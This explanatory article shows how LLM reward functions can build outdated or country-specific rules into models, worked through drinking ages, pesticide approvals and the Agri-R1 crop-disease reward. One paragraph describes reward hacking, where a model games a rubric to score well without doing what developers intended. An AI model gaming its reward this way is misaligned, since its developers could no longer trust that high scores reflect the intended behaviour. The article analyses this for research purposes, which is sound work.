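# Reward functions that build outdated or country-specific rules into AI models

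## Reward functions, rules and the ways a rule can be wrong

A reward function scores a language model's answers during training, which then makes high-scoring answers more likely. People write reward functions at a particular time and in a particular country, and often include rules such as the minimum age for buying alcohol or which pesticides a farmer may spray. These rules differ between countries and change over time. If a reward function includes a rule without limiting it to the place and period where it applies, training can teach the model to repeat the rule to people in other countries and to keep repeating it after it is repealed.

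### From predicting text to earning a score

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they use a very large body of writing to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word. The pretrained model holds a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

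Developers call those later stages post-training. In the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, the first step is supervised training on roughly ten thousand questions with good answers. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but it learns to answer questions. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to build a scorer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a fresh set of questions, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour the answers that did well. Recipes have since grown much longer, but examples still come before reward. Some of the 2026 models that Lambert describes begin as a set of specialists (more than ten, for DeepSeek V4), each with its own reinforcement learning, which the developers then merge into one model.

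A supervised example contains the answer the model should imitate, so anyone who reads the training data can find bad answers. A reward instead ranks the model's own answers, making some more likely and others less likely. A rule can therefore shape the model through the reward even if no sentence in the training data states it.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest source is a word-list reward, which counts whether an answer contains terms from a fixed list. It is loosely related to the rewards that developers use for mathematics and programming, where a program compares the result with a known solution or runs the code. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes those rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check. A word list extends the method to open questions by checking vocabulary instead. In *Agri-R1* (Zhang, Wang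 and colleagues, 2026), for example, a crop-disease model's answers about disease control earned points for containing terms from set lists. Anyone can read a word list and see what it rewards, but the list stays the same until somebody edits it.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader scores the answer. The grader is whatever program or model applies the reward function, and for a rubric it is normally another language model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. In one version of their reward, the grader marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met, $\sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$. The weights were 1.0 for an "essential" criterion,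 0.7 for an "important" one and 0.3 for an "optional" one. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one scores 0.5. In another version, which did better overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten. Rubrics let developers train on questions that have no checkable solution, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

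The third source involves no written standard at all. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual formula, which Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out, turns a difference in score into a probability:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

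Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the two scores are equal, a person is equally likely to prefer either answer. If one answer scores a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts $r$ until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If the people who made those choices favoured answers that matched the law where they lived, the reward model's parameters now encode that law, but there is no line of text to inspect or correct. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

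### What the score does to the model

Whatever its source, the score has to become a change in the parameters. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question (64 in the original experiments), the grader scores them, and each answer receives an advantage:

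$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Training makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms limit how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from its starting point.

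Suppose the question is how old a person must be to buy beer, and the grader gives 1 to any answer that states 21 and 0 to any other. The model writes eight answers, of which two state 21 and six state 18. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each answer with 21 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each answer with 18 gets about −0.58. Over many rounds, this moves the model from mostly answering 18 to mostly answering 21. Once all eight answers state 21, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect. The calculation never depends on whether 21 is correct for the person asking.

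The example assumes that the model could already produce both numbers, and there is some evidence that reinforcement learning often works on answers a model can already produce. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model of seven billion parameters before and after GRPO. After training, the model's most frequent answer was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right had not improved. Training seemed to have made correct answers more likely where the model could already produce them. This result comes from one small model tested on mathematics problems in early 2024. Lambert thinks that light post-training draws out what pretraining put in, but that this is probably not true of the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. For something as short as an age limit, though, a reward only needs to make an available answer more likely, and the arithmetic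 is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Rules and their scope

Whether 21 is wrong depends on the rule's scope, which has three parts: the place where the rule applies, the dates when it is in force, and its subject, meaning the people, things and acts it covers. The place is often a country, but it can be a state or a union of countries, so lawyers call it a jurisdiction.

In the United States the drinking age is 21, except in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, where it is 18. The uniform age across the states is fairly recent. Congress passed a law in 1984 that cut federal highway money for states with a lower age, and by July 1988 all fifty had set theirs at 21. In Queensland, Australia, the age was also 21 until 1974, when the state lowered it to 18. In neighbouring New South Wales it has been 18 since 1905, when it was raised from 16. The rules can also depend on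 the drink and the setting. Some countries allow beer and wine at a younger age than spirits, and many drinking laws cover purchases or public places and mostly don't restrict drinking at home. In England and Wales, a child of five may legally drink at home under supervision.

Whether "the legal drinking age is 21" is true depends on the place and the date. A reader who finds the sentence in an American leaflet infers where and when it applies without noticing. A criterion in a reward function lacks that context, so a grader will apply the rubric item "states that the buyer must be 21" to a question from Ohio and to the same question from Sydney.

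Leaving out a rule's scope produces two kinds of error. An outdated rule was in force when the reward was written but no longer is. A reward written in Brisbane in 1973, for instance, would have contained an outdated drinking age a year later. A misplaced rule is in force somewhere, but the model applies it to a user it does not cover, for example by giving the American drinking age to a customer in Sydney. A rule can also be misplaced within the right country if the model applies it to the wrong subject, as when it tells an English parent that a supervised ten-year-old may not have a sip of wine at home because the age for buying it is 18.

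In both cases, whoever wrote the reward may have made no mistake, because the rule was correct where and when they wrote it. A careful review at the time would have passed it. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a standard way of scoring AI outputs against an institution's policies, acknowledges this problem in its own method. Scoring calibrated to the policy of year one may be systematically off by year three, even if the model hasn't changed. Stańczak and colleagues give examples of both errors from social norms rather than law. A model applies a norm in the wrong place if it suggests a bar for the evening to a user in a region that prohibits alcohol. Their example of an outdated norm is a model that treats remote work as unprofessional because most of its training text predates the COVID-19 pandemic.

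### Three faults behind one wrong answer

If a person in Sydney asks a model how old they must be to buy beer and the model answers 21, the answer alone is not enough to tell what went wrong.

The model may never have learned the Australian rule. This is unlikely for drinking ages, since so much has been written about them, but it is common for rules that changed recently, because a model's knowledge stops where its pretraining data stops. Lambert gives the example of asking who is president today, which a model will struggle to answer on its own but can answer with one web search. The natural remedy is newer training data or access to a search tool.

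Or the model may have learned both rules and chosen the American one. If the question did not mention Sydney, the model had little to indicate which rule applied, and its training data contains a lot of American text. The remedy is to state the location in the question or have the model ask for it.

The remaining possibility is that the model can state the Australian rule under some wording of the question, but answers 21 because that answer earned points in training. This is the fault that a reward function creates, and the other two remedies do not fix it. More data about Australian law would improve the model's knowledge, but the next round of training on the old reward would again make answers that used it less likely. If the model instead searches for the age during training, finds 18 and reports it, the grader in the example above gives it zero. Fixing the fault requires changing the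 reward and then training the model again, because editing a rubric does not change parameters that the old rubric has already shaped.

This fault resembles reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rubrics are open to it because training optimises the model to pass the rubric as the grader applies it, and the rubric only approximates the aim behind it. In the drinking-age case the rubric also differs from its aim, but the model has exploited nothing and does exactly what the criterion asks. A more accurate grader is a sensible defence against a model that games its rubric, but here it would enforce the wrong age more consistently.

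These faults can also reinforce each other. A model that favours American rules because of its pretraining data will answer 21 more often, and a reward that favours 21 everywhere will strengthen that tendency. It may then be hard to tell how much of the error comes from the data and how much from the reward, and correcting only one may not change the answer.

### Changing norms as an open problem

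Several papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, discuss the wider problem of changing norms. Stańczak and colleagues observe that much more work has gone into updating the facts in a model than into adapting it to norms that evolve. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn of "value lock-in", where assistants that adapt too slowly hold their users to old values while conditions change. Their evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations, not from observed users. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls alignment a moving target and adds that widespread use of AI may help to move it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, is the closest to the present subject because it explicitly discusses regulations. It points out that the traditional procedure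 assumes one round of alignment on a fixed set of preferences, and that repeating the whole procedure whenever a regulation changes is impractical.

Most of this literature is about values, where people disagree over what the new target should be. The target is easier to identify for legal rules, because a legislature or regulator publishes the text and the date it takes effect. A developer can quickly look up the current drinking age in Queensland, for example. The practical difficulty is the number of rules and revisions to track. That number is far greater for pesticide approvals than for drinking ages, because each jurisdiction keeps its own list of pesticides and revises it often.

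## How pesticide approvals differ between countries and change over time

A country's pesticide rules are a long list of separate permissions, each for a particular product on particular crops, and the regulator can change one without changing the others. The fungicide chlorothalonil is on the word list used to score the crop-disease model Agri-R1. Whether a farmer may spray it depends on the country, the product, the crop and the date. The sentence "chlorothalonil is allowed" is therefore even less complete than "the drinking age is 21", since a country usually has only one drinking age, or a few. A farmer who exports must also consider the rules of the country where the food will be sold.

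### What a regulator approves

Every pesticide contains an active substance, the chemical or organism that acts on the pest. Manufacturers mix it with other ingredients, which may help it dissolve or stick to leaves, and sell the mixture under a brand name. Regulators assess the active substance separately from the product because many products can share one substance. They mainly examine how toxic the substance is and what happens to it in soil, water and living things. They also check whether each product works and whether people can use it safely as directed. Even when a substance is approved, farmers still need a product that the regulator has cleared.

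A pesticide product is approved only for certain uses. The label lists the permitted crops, the dose, and often the minimum number of days between the last spraying and the harvest. If it lists only wheat and barley, a farmer may not use the product on tomatoes, even if a different product with the same active substance is approved for tomatoes.

Regulators can also restrict how a pesticide is used without withdrawing its approval. *The USA lags behind other agricultural nations in banning harmful pesticides* (Donley, 2019) gives examples such as removing crops from the label, requiring protective equipment, and prohibiting spraying near sensitive habitats. Any of these restrictions can change the answer to "may I spray it on my tomatoes this week?" even though the pesticide is still approved.

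### The European Union's two levels

The European Commission approves active substances for the whole European Union, and each member state authorises the products containing them that its farmers may use. A substance with EU approval can therefore be on sale in one member state but not in another. Approvals expire, the first after at most ten years. To keep a substance on the market, a manufacturer has to apply for renewal and show that the substance still meets the standard.

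Withdrawing chlorothalonil involved both the EU and its member states. The EU's scientific review examined it as a fungicide on wheat, barley, tomato and potato, and found concerns as well as gaps in the evidence. On 29 April 2019 the Commission adopted Regulation 2019/677, which refused to renew its approval. According to INC's notice to the nut trade, *EU: Chlorothalonil Withdrawal* (2019), the regulation came into force on 20 May 2019, member states had until 20 November to withdraw their product authorisations, and any grace period they granted had to end by 20 May 2020.

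In the EU, the rules on whether wheat growers could use chlorothalonil changed every few months between May 2019 and June 2020. In early May 2019, growers could use it if the product was authorised for wheat. In September, it depended on whether their own government had already withdrawn that authorisation. In February 2020, only growers whose government had granted a grace period could still use the product. By June, the last grace periods had ended. For most of that year, the answer varied between EU countries, so a rule with a single date would have been wrong for some growers whichever date its writer chose.

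### Federal and state rules in the United States

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides for the whole country. States can add restrictions but cannot permit a use that federal law forbids. Growers in California and Iowa may therefore face different rules for the same product, so specifying "the United States", like specifying "the EU", can be too broad to identify which rules apply.

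The EPA also re-examines pesticides it has already approved, in a process called registration review that covers every aspect of a pesticide, including how much may remain on food. In February 2026, EPA's *Pesticide tolerances implementing registration review decisions for certain pesticides* (2026) finalised several changes that the agency had already found necessary or appropriate during such reviews. A regulator can therefore announce a change well before it becomes law, and someone who reads only the announcement may think the new rule already applies.

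Most pesticide cancellations in the United States happen because the maker gives up the approval, so anyone who tracks only bans will miss most of them. Donley counted 508 active substances that American farmers had used since 1970, of which 134 had been cancelled. In 97 of those cases, the company had asked for the cancellation or a time-limited approval had run out. The EPA cancelled the other 37 on its own initiative, only five of them in the most recent 18 years.

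### Brazil and China

Brazil and China issue explicit bans, which makes their lists of forbidden pesticides easier to read. In Brazil, as Donley described it in 2019, the agriculture ministry regulated pesticides together with the health agency ANVISA and the environment ministry. A 1989 law allowed them to ban substances that cause cancer, birth defects or genetic mutations, or that disrupt hormones. But they faced limits on how often they could re-evaluate a pesticide, and they were short of money and staff.

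China's agriculture ministry had banned or begun phasing out 50 pesticides by 2014 and was restricting another 30. It later announced that it would phase out 12 more by 2022. Because a phase-out's end date is known years ahead, anyone who keeps a list of approved pesticides can plan when to recheck it.

In the EU and the United States, a regulator ends a pesticide's use by revoking its approval. Using a pesticide without approval is unlawful, even if no one ever decided that it was dangerous. To find out whether a farmer may use a substance there, one has to check the register, the regulator's official list of what is permitted. A list of "banned" substances will leave out those that companies withdrew and those for which nobody ever applied for approval.

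### Residue limits and the exporting farmer

Approval governs which pesticides a farmer may spray, while separate residue limits set the highest amount of a pesticide that may lawfully remain on food sold in a market. In the United States, these limits are legally called tolerances, and the EPA sets them for named foods. In April 2026, for example, EPA's *Methoxyfenozide pesticide tolerances* (2026) set new limits for an insecticide on a list of foods and animal feeds. The request came from the Interregional Research Project Number 4, a public programme that gathers data for crops too small to repay a manufacturer's costs. If a food, including an imported one, has neither a tolerance nor an exemption for a pesticide, nobody may sell it with that residue.

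When a blueberry grower in Peru sells to American supermarkets, Peruvian law determines whether the grower may spray a given insecticide, and American law determines whether the berries may carry traces of it when they arrive. If Peru permits the spray but the United States has set no tolerance for its residue on blueberries, the grower can obey Peruvian law and still lose the sale. Even if there is an American tolerance, the grower still needs permission under Peruvian law to spray.

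Exporters therefore track foreign regulators' decisions. COLEAD is an association that supports farm exporters in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Its table *Changes to Plant Protection Product (PPP) approvals* lists changes to EU approvals during 2020 and the date from which each applied.

France bans two insecticides, acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, that the rest of the EU permits. Yet shops in France may sell imported produce treated with them, which the Ministère de l'Agriculture calls unfair competition in *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026). The law that the document describes, which took effect in August 2026, lets the agriculture minister ban imports of food with dangerous residues of substances that the EU prohibits. That power does not cover the two insecticides, since only France prohibits them.

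A question about spraying can therefore involve both the grower's location and the harvest's destination, and people often mention neither. A model cannot infer the destination from the grower's location alone.

### How far four large producers differed in 2019

Donley made the most detailed count of these differences, comparing the United States, the EU, Brazil and China, which together accounted for more than half the value of the world's farm production. The study classifies more than 500 active substances in each place as approved, banned, being phased out, not approved, or unknown.

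The EU and the United States do not formally issue bans, so a count of their bans depends on how the term is defined. Donley counted a substance as banned there if the regulator had refused it, cancelled its approval on its own initiative, or reported it as banned under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. A substance counted as "not approved" if the manufacturer had withdrawn it, its approval had expired, or it had never been approved. Donley made this distinction to separate decisions about safety from decisions about money.

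On that definition, American farmers could use 72 substances outdoors that the EU had banned or was phasing out. The figure was 17 for Brazil and 11 for China. Some substances appear in more than one of these counts, so there were 85 in total. Thirteen of them were banned or being phased out in at least two of the three places, and only two, the weedkiller paraquat and the insecticide phorate, in all three. More than half of the 85 were weedkillers, and 16 per cent were fungicides and related products.

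American farms used about 1.2 billion pounds of pesticides in 2016. Pesticides banned in the EU made up 322 million pounds of that, or 27 per cent, while those banned in China made up about 3 per cent and those banned in Brazil about 2 per cent. Advice based on ordinary American practice would therefore often have named a pesticide that farmers in the EU could not use.

By contrast, the United States had banned only two substances that the EU still approved, three that Brazil approved and two that China approved. Part of this contrast comes from the study's definition of a ban, which excludes voluntary cancellations. Most American cancellations are voluntary, but they make the substances just as unavailable to American farmers.

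The definition suits Donley's aim of comparing regulators, but the difference between a banned substance and one whose maker stopped paying the fees does not matter to a farmer asking what to spray. In 2016, the United States used about 15 million pounds of substances banned in all three other places. Including substances that were not approved there or whose status was unknown raises the total to 134 million pounds. The unknown cases make the larger figure an upper estimate, but it is more relevant for judging how often a recommendation from one country would fail in another.

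Donley works for the Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, and argues that the United States lags behind. Readers can use the study's counts without accepting that judgement, but the counts are out of date. They treat the EU as 28 members, including the United Kingdom, which has since left. In January 2020, the year after publication, the EU refused to renew its approval of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide then widely used in the United States, so the figure of 72 had already changed. The study also compares whole substances, so it leaves out cases where two countries approve the same substance for different crops.

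### Why regulators reach different answers

Two regulators can read the same toxicity studies and decide differently because their laws set different tests for approval. A substance's hazard is its capacity to cause harm, while its risk also depends on how much of it people and wildlife are exposed to. EU law includes a test based largely on hazard. Under this test, the authorities cannot approve a substance they recognise as causing cancer or genetic mutations, damaging reproduction or disrupting hormones, unless exposure is negligible. Substances that pass still undergo a risk assessment.

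American law gives more weight to exposure and to the pesticide's benefits. In general, a product must not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and the statute requires the EPA to consider economic and social costs and benefits when deciding what is unreasonable. Since 1996, exposure through food, water and home use has had to meet a separate standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Donley notes that the EPA still judges harm to farm workers and wildlife by weighing costs and benefits.

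Exposure estimates assume that people will follow the label, and a hazard test depends less on that assumption. But many useful substances are dangerous in large amounts and harmless in the amounts people encounter, and a hazard test can take them off the market even when growers have nothing else that works. Choosing between the two approaches is partly a question of how to act under uncertainty, which toxicology alone does not settle.

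Approvals also depend on crops and climate. Humid regions have more trouble with fungal disease than dry ones, and a country that grows no cotton has little need for cotton pesticides. Two of the thirteen substances in Donley's shorter list, tribufos and dicrotophos, are used in the United States only on cotton, which Europe grows on a much smaller scale. A manufacturer may decide that such a market does not justify the cost of applying for approval. Donley doubts that local conditions explain the differences in approval for the weedkillers on the list, since their American labels list weeds that are also a common nuisance where the products are banned.

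The reasons for these decisions are often local, which matters more to someone writing a reward function than the reasons themselves. A careful regulator's approval of a fungicide partly reflects its country's law and farming, so a developer cannot assume that an equally careful regulator elsewhere has made the same decision.

### Approvals that lapse and bans that loosen

The table gives some changes of status since 2019, with the legal act behind each.

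| Substance | Place | Change | Date | Legal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorothalonil | EU | Approval not renewed | In force 20 May 2019; grace periods over by 20 May 2020 | Regulation 2019/677 |
| Chlorpyrifos | EU | Approval not renewed | Applied from 16 January 2020 | Regulation 2020/18 |
| Chlorpyrifos-methyl | EU | Approval not renewed | Applied from 16 January 2020 | Regulation 2020/17 |
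| Thiacloprid | EU | Approval not renewed | Applied from 3 February 2020 | Regulation 2020/23 |
| Methoxyfenozide | US | Residue limits set for further foods | April 2026 | EPA final rule |
| Acetamiprid | France | Still banned, but exemptions possible for hazelnuts | August 2026 | Emergency farm law |
| Flupyradifurone | France | Still banned, but exemptions possible for apples, cherries and sugar beet | August 2026 | Emergency farm law |

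Regulators can change approvals at very short notice. The Commission published its refusals of chlorpyrifos, chlorpyrifos-methyl and thiacloprid on 13 January 2020, and two of them applied three days later. A reward function checked at New Year would have contained outdated rules before the end of the month.

EU governments can also grant temporary exemptions for pesticides that are otherwise unlawful, and some do so often. According to Grepinet (2026), in *La France est le pays d'Europe qui autorise le plus de pesticides*, an investigation for the French news site Vert, France's agriculture ministry granted more than 130 exemptions in 2025, the most in the EU, and was on course to exceed that number in 2026. ConsoGlobe's *Interdit en Europe… mais réautorisé en France* (2026) reported in April that France had temporarily allowed the insecticide spirotetramat again, after it had been off the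 EU market since 2024, and that campaign groups had gone to court over the decision. A French grower who relied only on the EU's list would have wrongly concluded that nobody could use spirotetramat that season.

US policy on the insecticide chlorpyrifos has reversed more than once. EPA had planned to ban it, but Scott Pruitt, who led the agency early in the first Trump administration, dropped the plan. In August 2021, EPA revoked every tolerance for chlorpyrifos, which farmers had used on many crops, including soybeans, broccoli, and fruit and nut trees. Without a tolerance, growers could not lawfully sell food with any chlorpyrifos residue, so the rule effectively banned its use on food crops, although it cancelled no registrations. EPA was concerned about harm to the nervous system, especially in children and during pregnancy. The agency later proposed another rule to reduce the amount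 of chlorpyrifos on food, which suggests that the complete revocation was no longer in effect. Someone who learned the rule in 2016, 2018 or late 2021 would have had a different idea each time of where US policy was heading.

The longest sequence of reversals concerns acetamiprid in France. Parliament legislated in 2016 to ban the neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees and other pollinators, and the ban came to cover acetamiprid and substances that act in the same way. In 2025 Parliament passed the Duplomb law, which would have allowed exemptions, but on 7 August the Constitutional Council, which can strike down legislation before it takes effect, removed that part. According to a summary by Italy's Corte costituzionale, the Council objected that the exemptions were open to every branch of farming, including those under no particular threat, and that nothing guaranteed they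 would be temporary. The Council concluded that Parliament had therefore left the constitutional right to a balanced and healthy environment without legal protection.

Most of the rest of the law survived, as the minister noted the next day in the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *Décision du Conseil constitutionnel sur la PPL Duplomb* (2025). A reader relying on the text parliament passed would have been right about most of its provisions but wrong about acetamiprid. In a separate case, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the ban against a challenge from Phyteis, which represents pesticide makers. A committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, recorded that ruling.

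The government's next attempt, the emergency farm law of 18 August 2026, closely addressed the Council's objections. It allows exemptions only for named crops, and each lasts one year and can be renewed at most twice. Growers cannot apply until Anses, the national food safety agency, has found that the conditions are met, and the ban stays if it finds that they are not. The Constitutional Council accepted this version but acknowledged that both insecticides affect biodiversity, water and soil, according to *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*, a report by the parliamentary television channel LCP. On 21 October 2026, according to the same report, a committee rejected an attempt by opposition members to restore the full ban.

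The French law that was reported to have "brought back" two insecticides only created a procedure. In the following months, it did not by itself give any beet grower the right to spray anything. *Betteraves sucrières* (2026), an article by the anti-pesticide campaign group Générations Futures, reports that on 24 November a council that oversees the use of neonicotinoids supported an exemption for flupyradifurone on sugar beet, despite reservations from the national agricultural research institute. Anses expects to decide in mid-January 2027, according to Boursorama's *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide* (2026), and until then the ban still applies to beet.

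## Rewards built from word lists: a crop-disease model scored on pesticide names

Agri-R1, which appeared in January 2026, is a model that answers questions about photographs of plants, such as which disease a plant has and how to control it. Zhang and colleagues made it by using GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters. The reward function gave points to answers that named chlorothalonil, a fungicide that growers in the EU had been unable to use for more than five years. The researchers published the reward in unusual detail, including more than half of the terms it counts for treatment questions, so a reader can work out by hand roughly what a given answer about pesticides would have scored.

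### Where the questions and answers came from

The questions come from a collection of crop-disease photographs introduced in *A Multimodal Benchmark Dataset and Model for Crop Disease Diagnosis* (2025). The collection has 137,000 images and about a million question-and-answer pairs. Its makers gathered advice on controlling each disease as ordinary text, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 turn it into questions and answers. The fields they list for the collection don't include a place or a date. If a piece of advice came from a handbook written for one country in one decade, the record of that was probably lost before anyone designed a reward.

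Zhang and colleagues used 19 per cent of the available samples. They wanted each answer to include its reasoning, but plant pathologists are expensive, so they had DeepSeek-VL2 write the reasoning in three or four steps and GPT-4 mark it out of ten. They sent reasoning that scored below eight back to DeepSeek-VL2 with GPT-4's criticisms, and dropped the sample after two failed rewrites.

GPT-4 marked the reasoning on five criteria worth two points each: accuracy, completeness, detail, relevance and clarity. Accuracy meant identifying the right plant and disease without making anything up. No criterion covered whether a grower could legally follow the advice, so reasoning that recommended a withdrawn pesticide could still get full marks.

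One example from Zhang and colleagues comes close to this. The question is how to prevent and control early blight, a fungal disease of tomatoes. The reference answer recommends rotating crops, clearing away infected debris, and spraying chlorothalonil and mancozeb every 7 to 10 days. The generated reasoning repeats both names and adds doses of 1.5 grams per litre for chlorothalonil and 2 grams per litre for mancozeb. It also recommends wearing protective gear and avoiding overhead watering. GPT-4 gave the generated reasoning a score of 9.0.

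A tomato grower in Spain who followed the example's dose and schedule in 2026 would have been breaking the law. Where both fungicides are registered for tomatoes, the example may be good advice, and its mark is understandable.

### How the reward adds up

An answer can earn up to 3.0 points:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}, \qquad R_{\text{format}} \le 0.5,\; R_{\text{answer}} \le 2.0,\; R_{\text{reasoning}} \le 0.5$$

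The format part of the reward gives the model points for separating its reasoning from its final answer, writing at least four numbered steps of reasonable length, and keeping both the reasoning and the answer within set length limits. A final answer of 15 to 200 characters gets full marks for length.

The reasoning part is also scored by matching text. Half of its 0.5 points go to signs of logical connection, such as a sentence in which "symptom" is followed by "indicate". The rest go to professional vocabulary ("chlorosis", "necrosis") and to words suggesting that the model has observed, analysed and concluded. Fluent but mistaken reasoning could therefore score well.

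Two thirds of the total therefore depends on the final answer, which the program scores according to the kind of question. For a diagnosis, it takes the plant and the disease from the reference answer and looks for them in the model's answer. The plant is worth 0.8 points and the disease 1.2. Because a disease can have many names, Zhang and colleagues wrote lists of synonyms and gave partial credit for near misses. An exact match with any synonym earns full credit, a long name with one word missing earns 85 per cent, and looser matches earn 70, 50 or 25 per cent. If the reference is "Tomato Bacterial Spot" and the model writes "tomato with bacterial infection", it gets 0.8 for the plant and 0.6 (50 per cent) for the disease, a total of 1.4 out of 2.0.

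A fixed list suits this task fairly well, because early blight is the same disease in Ohio and Spain and will still be the same next year. The list does have flaws. For example, it includes "target spot" both as a synonym for early blight and as a separate disease, so a model that confuses the two can still score full marks. But that overlap is a mistake in every country, and any plant pathologist who reads the list can find it.

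For questions about treatment, the program counts terms in four categories. The table shows each category's points and the terms listed for it in the paper's appendix.

| Category | Points for one, two, and three or more terms | Printed terms | Number printed | Number stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 | azoxystrobin, benomyl, Bordeaux mixture, captan, chlorothalonil, copper, fungicide, mancozeb, metalaxyl, propiconazole, thiophanate, wettable powder | 12 | 16 |
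| Cultural practices | 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 | air circulation, crop rotation, debris removal, drainage, mulching, pruning, resistant varieties, sanitation, spacing | 9 | 15 |
| Application methods | 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 | application, dilution, dosage, foliar application, protective gear, spray | 6 | 11 |
| Timing | 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 | early stage, every 7-14 days, first sign, onset, preventive application, repeat, timing | 7 | 13 |

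The early blight example ends with the final answer "Crop rotation, sanitation, fungicide spray every 7-10 days". With the printed terms, it earns 0.3 for "fungicide", 0.35 for two cultural practices and 0.2 for "spray", for a total of 0.85 out of 2.0. It earns nothing for timing, because the printed term is "every 7-14 days". Adding "chlorothalonil" and "mancozeb" would double the pesticide score to 0.6 and raise the total to 1.15. The extra names make the answer more useful to a grower who is allowed to use those products and worse for one who is not, but the score would be the same in both cases.

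### The twelve pesticide terms

Eight of the twelve printed terms are names of synthetic fungicides: azoxystrobin, benomyl, captan, chlorothalonil, mancozeb, metalaxyl, propiconazole and thiophanate. "Copper" and "Bordeaux mixture" refer to older, copper-based treatments. "Fungicide" refers to a class of products, and "wettable powder" is a form in which manufacturers sell them. None of the terms includes a country, a date or a crop.

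By January 2026, five of the eight synthetic fungicides had no EU approval. Only one of them, chlorothalonil, appears in the earlier table of changed approvals. The EU had also ended its approval of propiconazole (Regulation 2018/1865), thiophanate-methyl (Regulation 2020/1498) and mancozeb (Regulation 2020/2087), and had refused to approve benomyl in 2002. American growers had lost benomyl too, after its maker gave up the registrations, but several of the other four were still ordinary choices for them.

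The list works as a rule only because the reward function scores an answer about treatment as good when it names the listed terms. The list itself contains no statement of law, including any claim that chlorothalonil is permitted.

The entries are also wrong for different reasons. Rewarding the model for naming chlorothalonil is outdated in the EU, where growers could once use it, and would be misplaced in a country that never approved it or approved it only for other crops. Rewarding benomyl is outdated in both the EU and the United States. Deleting benomyl would fix the problem for growers in both places, but deleting chlorothalonil would remove points for advice that is still lawful elsewhere, so editing the list cannot make it right for everyone.

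### Three answers about the same tomato plant

Zhang and colleagues had the model write three answers to each question because their processors didn't have enough memory for a fourth. Suppose the question is how to control early blight on tomatoes, and the three answers differ only in their advice on what to spray. The first recommends chlorothalonil, mancozeb and benomyl. The second recommends only azoxystrobin. The third names no substance and refers the grower to the national register to find a product authorised on tomatoes.

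| What the answer recommends | Listed terms | Pesticide score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorothalonil, mancozeb and benomyl | 3 | 0.6 | +1.22 |
| Azoxystrobin | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A product from the national register | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

The average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, which gives the advantages in the last column. Points that all three answers share, such as those for crop rotation, raise every score equally, so they do not affect the advantages. Training makes the answer with three fungicides more likely and the answer that refers the grower to the register less likely. The azoxystrobin answer scores exactly the average, so it has no direct effect.

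This ordering is backwards for a grower in the EU. The top-scoring answer names only substances that the EU does not approve, while the bottom one would have led the grower to something lawful. An American grower would also have trouble with the top answer because it includes benomyl. The register answer is right in both places and would stay right when the law next changes, since it relies on the regulator's current list instead of the model's memory.

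Telling a grower who asks what to spray to "check the register" gives them very little information, and a reward that scored such answers highly might produce a model that never recommended anything. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to favour specific advice. But their reward cannot distinguish an answer that is vague because the model lacks the relevant information from one that leaves the choice open because it depends on where the grower is.

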